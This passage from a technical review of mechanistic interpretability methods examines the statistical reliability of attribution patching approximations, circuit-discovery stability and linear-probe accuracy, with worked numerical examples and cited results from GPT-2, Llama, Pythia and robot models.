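Repeating the calculation does not reduce attribution patching's linearisation bias. Integrated gradients replaces this bias with a numerical error that shrinks as the number of steps grows. When all the input tokens move along the path together, researchers can check for this error by comparing the sum of the scores with the total change in the output. The exact integrals add up to that change, so a gap means the steps were too coarse. A small gap is weaker evidence that the steps were fine enough, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the sum.

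The check also can't detect a poorly chosen baseline, the reference input at the other end of the path. In the attention example, a corrupted prompt that lowers a from 5 to 4 has an effect of 0.011, and one that lowers it to −5 has an effect of 0.987. Integrated gradients with enough steps would reproduce either figure. The baseline is part of the estimand, just as the corrupted prompt is in exact patching.

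In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tried five corruptions on two models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In the model GR00T N1.7, reversing directions such as "left" and "right" had the largest estimated effects in the early layers, while deleting the whole instruction had the largest in the late layers. Replacing an object's name with that of an object absent from the scene had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. A ranking of layers by their importance for language would therefore depend on the corruption used.

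### Sampled Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, have no linearisation bias. A head's Shapley value is the average amount the score falls when that head is corrupted, taken over all possible orders of corrupting the network's heads one at a time. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads have too many orders to try, so researchers average over m orders drawn at random. This average is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value for any m, and its standard error is s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the fall in score across orders.

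Of the two redundant heads described earlier, the one that comes first in the order contributes 0.1 to the fall in the logit difference and the other contributes 2.9. Each head therefore has a Shapley value of 1.5, and the standard deviation s is 1.4. The standard error is 0.14 with 100 random orders and 0.014 with 10,000. Each order requires 145 runs of GPT-2 Small, so 100 orders require 14,500 runs on one prompt.

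Checking the sum cannot detect this sampling error, because the contributions within any single order add up to the total change, so even an estimate from one order passes. Repeating the calculation with new orders reveals the error, but repetition doesn't help with attribution patching, which returns the same wrong number each time.

An unbiased estimate of the Shapley value can still be a wrong estimate of a different quantity. The value of 1.5 differs from both the noising effect of 0.1 and the denoising effect of 2.9.

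Kramár and colleagues tested a sampling method meant to estimate single-component effects with less compute. They repeatedly patch a random subset of components, including each with probability p. A component's score is the average effect of the subsets that contain it minus the average effect of those that don't, so every run contributes to every component's score. The method is unbiased if the effects add up. For the two redundant heads, it would give 0.1 + 2.8p on average, or 0.24 when p is 0.05, instead of the correct 0.1.

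### A statistical bound on missed components

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues used attribution patching as a filter, then measured the highest-scoring components exactly. This catches false positives but misses important components with low estimates. They found that two common causes of these misses were saturated attention and cancellation. Cancellation occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly offsets its effect through later layers, so a small error in either part can make the estimate orders of magnitude too small.

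Their improved method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention softmax exactly and linearises only the computation after it. To disrupt cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting that layer's gradient to zero, and averages the absolute values of the results. They also average absolute values across prompts, which, like clipping, inflates the scores of erratic components.

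AtP\* can still miss components, so they added a way to limit how large the missed effects could be. They set aside the highest-scoring components (1,024 in their example) and apply the random-subset method to the rest. For each remaining component, they test the hypothesis that its true effect is at least θ. The upper confidence bound is the smallest θ that they can reject for all of them:

bound = largest value of (|estimated effect| + t × standard error)

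Here t depends on the chosen confidence level. It doesn't need the stricter threshold usually used when testing thousands of components, because the claim holds only if every test rejects. The bound tightens with more samples until it mostly reflects the largest missed effect. It assumes that effects are nearly additive and that the averages are roughly normal. A component whose effect shrinks when others are patched could go undetected.

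### How closely approximations match exact patching

In recent comparisons, agreement between attribution patching and exact patching ranged from near-perfect to almost none. Wulff and Cangelosi compared the two methods on selected layers of two robot models. The Pearson and rank correlations were 0.946 and 0.972 in GR00T N1.7, but only 0.089 and 0.097 in π0.5. For reversed directions in four layers of π0.5, attribution patching gave slightly positive effects (0.0002 to 0.0013), while exact patching gave clearly negative ones (about −0.05 to −0.35). Excluding the reversed directions raised the rank correlation only to 0.251, so the wrong signs explain only part of the disagreement.

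Agreement also varies between parts of the same network. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, propose a method that keeps the attribution patching formula but changes the backward pass. RelP treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant. It also replaces the slope of an activation function at a point with the ratio of output to input there, which is the slope of a straight line from zero to that point. Such a line can describe a large change better than the local slope. On 100 prompts from the names task, the Pearson correlations with exact patching included:

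| Model and component | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Small, feed-forward outputs | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large, feed-forward outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B, attention outputs | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| Qwen2-7B, feed-forward outputs | 0.471 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |

RelP nearly fixes the attribution scores for GPT-2's feed-forward blocks. Its results are much weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so I wouldn't extrapolate from GPT-2 to larger models.

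Estimates can also correlate perfectly with the exact effects and still have the wrong scale, for example if they are all half the true size. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. For GPT-2 on the names task, the error was 18.1% for attribution patching and 12.0% after adding the curvature term ½ δᵀHδ, which needs one more backward pass. Splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 3.0%, and integrated gradients with ten steps gave 3.3%. Errors as large as those of attribution patching can change which heads a study reports. Head 4.11, which helps detect repeated names, ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

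Other cases were harder. On Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that the one-step curvature correction overshot, raising the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. The five-step version reduced the error to 18.0%. Integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 steps and about 18.5% with 35. With enough steps, the integral should converge to the exact effect, so the remaining error probably has another cause, such as limited numerical precision or a mismatch between what the two procedures compute. On factual questions in Gemma-2-9B, attribution patching had an error of 60.8%, and the five-step correction reduced it only to 56.9%.

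### Effects of one component or of several together

Edin and colleagues question whether these comparisons should treat the exact effect of patching one component as the truth. Suppose two positions each have an attention weight of 0.5 and supply the same information. Lowering one position's attention score shifts weight to the other and leaves the output unchanged. As with the redundant heads, only a joint change has much effect, so exact single patching and the gradient both give an attribution score near zero.

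Their method, GIM, changes the backward pass to approximate the joint effect. It flattens the softmax so that the contributions no longer cancel, holds the normalisation divisor constant, and halves gradients wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. In the product example, halving reduces the estimate from 360 to the correct 180.

On a benchmark that scores circuits of various sizes by how much of the model's performance they keep, GIM averaged 2.13, integrated gradients 1.56, and plain attribution patching 0.93. On a second metric, which uses only the absolute values of the scores, GIM did about as well as integrated gradients. But when Zhang and Wang compared GIM and plain attribution patching with exact single-component effects, GIM was less accurate on 12 of 13 tasks. Its error for GPT-2 on the names task was 54.7%.

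The two results are compatible because GIM was measured against a different target in each. Estimating single effects accurately may not be the best way to find a circuit. On the names task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, circuits chosen by exact patching of single connections scored 1.21 on the benchmark, compared with 2.02 for those chosen by GIM. But GIM assumes that interacting attention scores always change together, and Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this will be wrong for some inputs and interventions.

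### Correcting the bias with a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that approximation errors often aren't random, which means that averaging over more prompts won't remove them. In an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error, and a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. Exact effects also vary between prompts, and Méloux and colleagues point out that approximation adds noise of its own.

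The remedy is to measure the error on a few calibration prompts and add it back:

corrected average = average approximate score on all prompts + average of (exact − approximate) on the calibration prompts

If the calibration prompts are a random sample, the corrected average is unbiased. The exact measurements are needed only to estimate the approximation's error, which usually varies less than the effect itself. On factual questions, the correction cut the error of average effects by 75% to 79% in two models. Across all settings tested, averaging the same exact measurements without the approximate scores gave 5.8 to 14.9 times as much error as the correction.

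The correction can also increase the error, as it did by 52% on the names task in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues had taken exact measurements only for the components with the largest approximate scores on each calibration prompt, so a component's measured errors came mainly from prompts where its score was unusually high. They consider the increase consistent with selection bias. Random sampling would avoid this problem but leave fewer measurements for the largest effects.

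They saw the same pattern within single prompts on Gemma-2-9B. Measuring neurons sampled from the whole range of scores, then shifting the unmeasured estimates by the sample's median error, lowered the average error by 17% to 26%. When they instead used the median error of the top-scoring neurons, the error rose in eight of nine settings across three models.

### Feature rankings under new data splits

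A study may also want to know whether a ranking would survive training the model on different data. In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025), Gan, Zikry and Allen split tabular datasets at random 100 times, trained a new model on each split and ranked the input features by importance. Their methods included integrated gradients and Shapley values. They compared the top k features of two rankings by average overlap:

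average overlap = (1/k) × Σ (features shared by both top-d lists) / d, summed over d from 1 to k

Two top-three lists that differ only in the order of first and second place have an overlap of (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67, the average of the overlaps for the top one, top two and top three. On one DNA dataset, a method that shuffles each feature and measures how much a random forest's accuracy drops had an overlap above 0.9, while every other method's overlap was below 0.3. No method was the most stable on all datasets, and more accurate models didn't reliably give more stable rankings.

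Some of this instability comes from differences between the models, since each split produced a new one. Rankings are also unstable when features have nearly equal importance. If two features have true importances of 0.50 and 0.48 and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.05, about 39% of studies will rank them in the wrong order. The estimates themselves could still be accurate enough for most purposes.

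### Retraining noise in scores for training examples

Training-data attribution assigns a model's behaviour to the examples it learned from. A common estimand is how much the output on some prompt would change if one example were missing from the training data. Measuring this directly means retraining, and every new seed changes the output too. With m runs that include the example and m that leave it out, the standard error is

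σ × √(2/m)

where σ is the standard deviation of the output across seeds. Suppose σ is 0.1 logits and the example's true effect is 0.002. With one run of each kind, the standard error is 0.14, about 70 times the effect. Getting it down to 0.001 would take 40,000 training runs. Using the same seed for both runs in a pair helps if their outputs remain correlated. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the total to 4,000.

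Influence functions use the gradients and curvature of one trained model to approximate the effect of giving a training example slightly less weight, without retraining. Repeating the calculation on that model gives exactly the same score, but a model trained with another seed could rank the examples differently. Scores from one model may be enough for a claim about that model, but a claim about an example's usual effect on a model requires an average over seeds.

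Researchers can also train many models on random halves of the data and compare the models trained with a given example to those trained without it. Every run then provides information about every example, as with random subsets of components. However, this estimates the example's average effect in a training set half the size of the original, which has fewer near-duplicates to make up for the example's absence.

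## How noisy scores turn into unstable circuits

Automated circuit discovery turns a long list of scores into a short list of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and a reported circuit may keep only a few dozen. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Score every edge on every prompt, either by exact patching or by a faster gradient method such as edge attribution patching.
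2. Average each edge's scores over the prompts.
3. Keep the edges whose averages have the largest absolute values, up to a chosen number.
4. Remove any edge that no longer connects to the rest, and report what is left as the circuit.

Each average has a standard error, but step 3 reduces the average to a yes or no, so a reader of the finished diagram can't tell an edge that ranked near the top from one that barely qualified.

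### How much circuits change

Méloux and colleagues measured the effect of this procedure in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They used three tasks: the names task, choosing a verb that agrees with its noun, and finishing a range of years with a later year. They tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

The exact edge effects described earlier had a coefficient of variation of about 0.5, meaning their standard deviation across prompts was about half the absolute value of their mean. For attribution patching, the coefficient was often above 1.

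The team reran the whole search on 100 bootstrap datasets, on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts. They compared pairs of circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges the two circuits have in common divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They also recorded the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

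| What changed | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share 72% of their edges, whereas two random sets of a few dozen edges would share almost none. An index of 0.561 is still well below the 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest as a minimum.

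The averages combine very different results. On the names task, the bootstrap index was 0.67 for GPT-2 Small but 0.39 and 0.34 for the two Llama models. On verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, it was a perfect 1.00, apparently because the circuit was a single edge. The paraphrase row leaves out verb agreement because the team did not paraphrase those prompts. On the five combinations of model and task that all three rows cover, the mean indices are about 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

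Changing the method's settings can have an even larger effect. On the names task in the instruction-tuned Llama, the circuit from one variant of attribution patching had an index of only 0.071 with the median circuit of the comparison. But both circuits were tiny. Together they contained 14 distinct edges and shared only one, so a second shared edge would have raised the index to 0.15.

The index also falls when circuits differ in size. In the base Llama model, one variant kept 448 edges, and its index with the seven-edge median circuit was 0.016. Since 7/448 is 0.016, the larger circuit must have contained all seven edges.

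### Precise averages and near-ties

A coefficient of variation of 0.5 describes how much an edge's effect varies between prompts, not the uncertainty of the average. With 100 independent prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.5/√100 = 0.05 times the mean, or 5%. Even with a coefficient of 1, it is only 10%. Méloux and colleagues describe the signal-to-noise ratio of the approximate scores as often below 1, which is true of a single prompt but not of an average over 100.

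Circuits can be unstable even when every average is this precise. In an invented example, a program keeps the top ten edges. Five edges have a true average effect of 1 logit, another ten have effects between 0.495 and 0.505 logits, and the rest are near zero. With 100 prompts, the standard error for each edge in the middle group is about 0.025 logits, which is 2.5 times the group's range.

The circuit always includes the five strong edges, and its other five are drawn almost at random from the middle group. If the errors are independent, two studies will agree on about half of those five, and the average Jaccard index between their circuits will be about 0.61. With 10,000 prompts the standard error would be 0.0025, still more than twice the typical gap between the scores of neighbouring edges. The scores are sound, but the program has to choose five edges from ten that are practically tied,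 and the choice makes little difference to the circuit's total effect.

Better scores can remove some of the instability. Integrated gradients multiplies an edge's average gradient by the total change in its activation. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply each step's gradient by the change during that step, so gradients count more at steps where the activation changes more. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits in four models. The circuits from their method overlapped at least as much as those from integrated gradients and were similarly faithful.

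### Does the bootstrap exaggerate the instability?

A bootstrap dataset of N prompts omits any given original prompt with probability (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37%, so it contains about 63% of the distinct prompts. Bootstrap averages still vary around the original average about as much as averages over fresh datasets vary around the true value, so the omissions don't exaggerate the instability of averages.

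When edges have nearly tied scores, the bootstrap should make circuits look slightly more stable than they are. In the example above, the original 100 prompts put the ten middle edges in an accidental order, and every resample inherits part of that order, while fresh datasets would not. This reasoning applies to plain averages, and other procedures may react differently to repeated prompts.

The results were the opposite, with new datasets giving a higher index than the bootstrap. Méloux and colleagues take this to mean that individual edges fluctuate with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts. But new datasets contain sampling noise too, so if they were otherwise similar, they should have produced at least as much instability.

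The bootstrap datasets and the new datasets probably weren't similar. On the names task in the instruction-tuned Llama, the bootstrap circuits had a mean error of 0.69, compared with 0.22 for circuits from new datasets. A circuit from the settings comparison, which involved no resampling, also had an error of 0.69, so the high error seems to come from the original dataset or setup and not from resampling. The comparison therefore can't show whether the bootstrap exaggerates instability. Testing that would require bootstrap and fresh datasets of the same size from the same generator.

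Researchers can also use the bootstrap in a way that understates uncertainty. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) use it in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* to keep only edges whose scores have a consistent sign. They compute the standard deviation of each edge's score across resamples and divide it by the square root of the number of resamples. But that standard deviation already estimates the standard error. With 100 resamples, the division makes the interval ten times too narrow, and more resamples would narrow it further without any new data. The filter might still improve circuits, but its intervals don't show how much a score would change on new prompts.

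### The edges that keep coming back

Some edges stay in the circuit under almost any change of settings. Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once on the later-year task in GPT-2 Small and collected 330 circuits. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, and 94 appeared in at least 30% of them. Their frequency list has four edges above 80% and seven above 70%, although they write that seven are above 80%.

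Image models also have a stable core. In *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of repeated runs, and stability rose steadily with the size of the dataset, as it should if sampling noise causes much of the variation. *CIRCUS* (2026) compared 25 configurations of one method and found that 625 edges, 2.5% of the total, appeared in all of them. Their mean influence was about 70 times that of edges that appeared in only one configuration. But the correlation between an edge's stability and the measured effect of ablating it was only 0.29, so stability is a weak guide to causal importance.

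The most detailed evidence comes from Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task in which five tokens recur and the model has to predict the token that followed them the first time. They ran the task with tokens from four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, and with a mixture. They found circuits with ACDC, a program that tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. Three runs per model in each of the five conditions gave 75 circuits.

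The average Jaccard index between two runs in the same condition was 0.795 in the smallest model and 0.385 in the largest. Runs in different conditions overlapped slightly less, by 0.013 to 0.032, which could suggest that the models process rare and common words differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this by adding the edges found in only one condition to those found in all five. The added edges improved accuracy in the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as in the condition they came from. As a check, the team trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference.

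The edges found in all five conditions recovered, by themselves, 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding the edges found in most conditions raised this to at least 99% in the four larger models. If a network can use any one of several edges, each run may keep a different one, and the intersection of all the runs will then contain none of them.

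### When several circuits fit equally well

Some of the variation between circuits may come from non-identifiability rather than error. Non-identifiability means that several explanations fit equally well, even with unlimited data. For example, either of the two redundant heads described earlier could keep the logit difference at 2.9 out of 3.0 on its own, so a circuit containing only head A would score the same as one containing only head B.

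In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its answers perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 consistent labellings.

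The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not eliminate the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The counts appear to include circuits that only add unneeded parts to a smaller one, so not all the circuits are rival explanations. Still, different labellings of one circuit can describe different algorithms.

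Using more prompts reduces sampling noise but doesn't resolve non-identifiability. A program with a fixed rule for breaking ties could return the same circuit from every large dataset, giving a Jaccard index of 1, even if a dozen other circuits fit just as well. Low overlap doesn't prove non-identifiability either. In GPT-2 Small, the bootstrap indices sometimes formed separate clusters, which could mean several circuits are valid or just that a few edges score near the threshold. Running each of two circuits on the other's prompts, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did, is more informative than comparing their edges.

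Circuits could also differ because they perform different computations. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 Small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They conclude that there may be no single circuit for the whole task. In one case, they patched a circuit from one prompt into another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

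The average index of 0.799 for paraphrases excludes verb agreement, so it does not necessarily contradict this result. The copying results also show that low overlap alone does not establish separate mechanisms. A stronger test would be to run each template's circuit on all the other templates.

### Faithfulness scores depend on the ablation

Researchers often defend a circuit by its faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the full model's output when they ablate everything else. In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then retested the names circuit of GPT-2 Small, whose published score was 87%, and changed one choice at a time:

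- Ablating the edges outside the circuit, instead of whole components, gave substantially higher scores. With token positions specified, the median was well over 100%.
- Replacing activations with values from another prompt gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole components.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions, lowered the score.
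- Scores were higher for one order of the two names than for the other, and they rose with the number of prompts used to compute the average activations.

Miller and colleagues argue that researchers should ablate edges when they test a circuit defined by edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit than when they kept only the selected edges. But keeping the extra connections lowered the score for the names circuit, so researchers can't correct for this choice with a fixed adjustment.

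Scores for single prompts need extra care. On one verb-agreement prompt, Wu and colleagues found that a circuit of 31 edges missed the model's effect by 27%, while some larger circuits missed it by about 8,000%. Such extreme values came mostly from prompts with the near-zero denominators described earlier. Absolute errors on those prompts tended to be smaller than on other prompts.

### Testing circuits against explicit hypotheses

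Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the single faithfulness score with three tests. Equivalence requires the circuit's chance of outscoring the full model on a random prompt to be between 40% and 60%. Independence requires the scores of the rest of the network, once the circuit is removed, to be statistically independent of the full model's. Minimality requires each of the circuit's edges to matter more than most edges on random paths added to the circuit.

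| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Continuing repeated text | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Names task | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

These are demanding standards, and the circuits that failed them were still far from random. Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the edges from two of these circuits with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

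Passing is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each test assumes that the circuit has the ideal property unless the data show otherwise, so a circuit is more likely to pass when there are few prompts. The equivalence test ignores how much the circuit and the model differ on each prompt, so a circuit that does slightly better than the model on half the prompts and far worse on the other half would pass.

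### What a certified circuit guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal guarantee against small changes in the data. The method makes 1,000 reduced copies of the dataset, deleting each example with probability p, and runs the discovery program on every copy. A component enters the certified circuit if the program selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, after an allowance for sampling error. The method leaves out components that the program rejects just as consistently, as well as those it neither selects nor rejects consistently.

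With 99.9% confidence, the guarantee covers any dataset that differs from the original by up to r insertions, deletions or substitutions, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The formula holds because a reduced copy omits all r changed examples with probability pʳ, in which case the program receives the same data as before. The changes can shift a component's selection rate by at most 1 − pʳ. The defaults for images are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which give r = 1 and a maximum shift of 0.4. If the program selected a component in 96% of runs, it would still select it in at least 56% after one change. Anani and colleagues state that the certified decision stays the same, but it follows only that the component keeps its majority. Its selection rate could fall below the 95% needed for certification.

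Changing one image is also a much smaller change than drawing a new sample, which changes every image. Protecting against more changes requires deleting more data. With τ at 0.95, covering five changes means deleting about 89% of the examples from each copy, which can harm the search when the dataset is small. On larger datasets, Anani and colleagues reached r = 59.

The 1,000 runs take only about 2.4 times as long as one, because the method stores the results computed for each example and reuses them. The time saved would probably be much smaller for a program like ACDC, because each of its steps depends on which edges the program has already removed.

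The guarantee covers stability, not correctness. A program that returned the same arbitrary edges for every dataset would pass for any r. The certified circuit can also miss redundant heads. If half the runs select head A and the other half select head B, the circuit will contain neither.

In the published tests, leaving out unstable components did little harm and often helped. On three language tasks in GPT-2 Small, certified and ordinary circuits both had perfect accuracy, but the certified ones had 38% to 75% fewer edges. However, Anani and colleagues tuned p and τ for each of these tasks and reported the best setting. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, certified circuits were about half the size of ordinary ones and raised accuracy from 83% to 95%.

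## Probe accuracies and similarity scores

Patching measures how a component affects the output, while probing measures what information its activations contain. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in an activation vector h by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the probabilities fit the labels of the training examples. The language model itself does not change.

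Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, used this procedure to test whether activations distinguish true medical statements from false ones. They paired each of 500 exam questions with one right and one wrong answer and asked four language models whether each answer was correct. They trained probes on the activations for 400 questions and tested them on the other 100. They scored the probes by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

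A high score on new examples shows that a property is linearly decodable in the population those examples came from, but the score may not carry over to another population. When Mishra and colleagues applied the same probes to two other collections of medical exam questions, the AUC fell by 0.12 on one and by 0.21 on the other.

A probe's high accuracy does not show how much of the task the probe learned by itself, or whether the model uses the information. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention, such as patching or amnesic probing. Amnesic probing removes the information from the activations and measures whether the output changes.

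### How much the probe learns by itself

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input. For example, a probe trained to label parts of speech could score well by memorising each word's label, such as "verb" for "walk", even if the network represents nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this kind of memorisation. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this control task only by identifying each word and memorising its label. They then defined

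selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Their results for ELMo, a language model from 2018, were:

| Probe and ELMo layer | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 hidden units, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

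The probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task, so its small advantage on the real task could easily come from memorisation. The ranking of the layers also depends on the score used, since the first layer has higher accuracy but the second has higher selectivity.

Selectivity is still a standard recommendation, for example in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). But control accuracy depends on more than the probe's capacity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a lookup table with no learned parameters can solve the control task. The table returns the label a word had in training and guesses the most common label for new words. If 5% of test words are new and the guess is wrong for 90% of them, the table scores 95.5%.

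Control accuracy also depends on the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that it dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. ELMo's second layer may therefore have higher selectivity simply because individual words are harder to identify there. Selectivity seems sound for comparing two probes on the same activations but less so for comparing layers.

Voita and Titov proposed an alternative in 2020, description-length probing, which takes into account how quickly a probe learns. Imagine a sender who has the activations and labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits a first batch of labels in full, and both train the same probe on it. They use the probe's probabilities to compress the next batch, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

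description length = bits for the first batch − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, probe trained on earlier batches)

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and the first 100 take one bit each to send. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take about 0.15 bits each, for a description length of 237 bits. A probe that learns more slowly might, after the same first 100 labels, give the correct label a probability of only 0.6 until it has seen 800 examples and 0.9 afterwards, for a total of 646 bits. The two probes would be equally good by the end, but the second would need far more data. Random labels take many bits to send because learning one word's label doesn't help to predict another's. The description length still depends on the type of probe, so researchers still have to choose one.

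### Test examples that resemble training examples

A probe's accuracy on held-out examples can be misleading if those examples are near-copies of training examples. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports an AUC close to 1 in a control condition where the probe should have had nothing to find. The dataset contained identical or nearly identical activation vectors, and a random split had put copies in both the training and held-out sets. The experimenters fixed this by keeping each cluster of copies in a single set.

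*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) withdraws an earlier result because of a similar problem. Each example was a pair of replies to the same request, one of which a person had preferred. A probe trained on the difference between the two replies' activations appeared to pick the preferred one 84.5% of the time, but its test examples came from the same pairs as its training examples. When Kirin put each pair entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, accuracy fell to 61.5%.

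Leakage can also push accuracy below chance. The two replies in a pair share the whole conversation before them but have opposite labels. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the training example closest to the test reply may well have the opposite label. Kirin's probe for single replies scored 21.75% with this leak and 54.9% without it. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, saw accuracy rise from 24.4% to 56% at one layer after keeping each pair in the same split. A score far below 50% on a balanced two-way task is a reason to check how the data were split.

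Grouped cross-validation prevents leakage and helps measure it. The researcher assigns each example to a group, such as its template, topic or pair, and divides the groups into, say, five folds. The researcher then trains a probe on four folds and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until every fold has been the test set. Leakage inflates the accuracy from an ordinary random split by the difference between that accuracy and the grouped one.

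The gift sentences described earlier show how large the inflation can be. GPT-2 Small failed on almost all the sentences about "the keys" and on few of the others. A probe that predicted failure only when the word "keys" appeared would be right on 278 of the 300 sentences, or 92.7%. If each object's sentences were kept in one fold, the probe would be tested on "keys" without having been trained on it, and would presumably predict success. Its accuracy would then be 79.7%, the same as always predicting success, so the inflation is 13 percentage points. The 92.7% figure is a fair estimate of accuracy on new sentences about the same eight objects, while 79.7% is a fair estimate for objects not in the training data.

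Other studies have found very little inflation. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) tests whether probes can detect errors in problems built from templates. Grouped and ordinary splits gave AUCs within 0.003 of each other for all five models. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) compared the two kinds of split for probes that detect whether a sentence is about, for example, a man or a woman, and found inflation of at most 0.011. Each sentence context appeared with both labels, so recognising the context did not help a probe predict the label. Datasets collected from existing text usually lack this balance.

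### Eighty per cent on 100 items

An accuracy p on n independent test items has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 80% on 100 items, this is √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 88%. The Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples, runs from 71% to 87%. A second probe that scored 75% on another 100 items would not be clearly worse, because the 5-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side of 80% would take about 1,540 items.

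This interval is calculated with the trained probe held fixed, so it doesn't account for how much the probe's weights would change with other training data. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) measured false positive rates in simulations where there was nothing to detect, using two tests with a nominal rate of 5%. A bootstrap that resampled the items without refitting the probe gave false positives up to 8.7% of the time. A permutation test, which shuffles the labels and refits the probe each time, gave them at most 2.5% of the time.

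A precise score can also be unimpressive compared with a suitable baseline. Yen tested whether a probe could tell when a language model had replaced an altered date in a text with the true date from memory. The probe's highest AUC at any layer was 0.98, on 170 claims, but random directions in activation space at that layer mostly scored between 0.09 and 0.91. Yen suspects that the two groups of claims differ along directions in which activations vary a lot, so a random direction often picks up part of the difference. After a correction for testing 21 layers, the probe beat random directions only at the last layer, and not even there when the random directions matched the spread of the claims' activations.

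### When a probe finds nothing

A score near chance is weak evidence that a property is absent. The information might be present in a nonlinear form or at another layer or token, or the test might be too small to detect it. When a probe's scores are unrelated to the labels, the AUC on a separate test set averages 0.5 and has a standard deviation of

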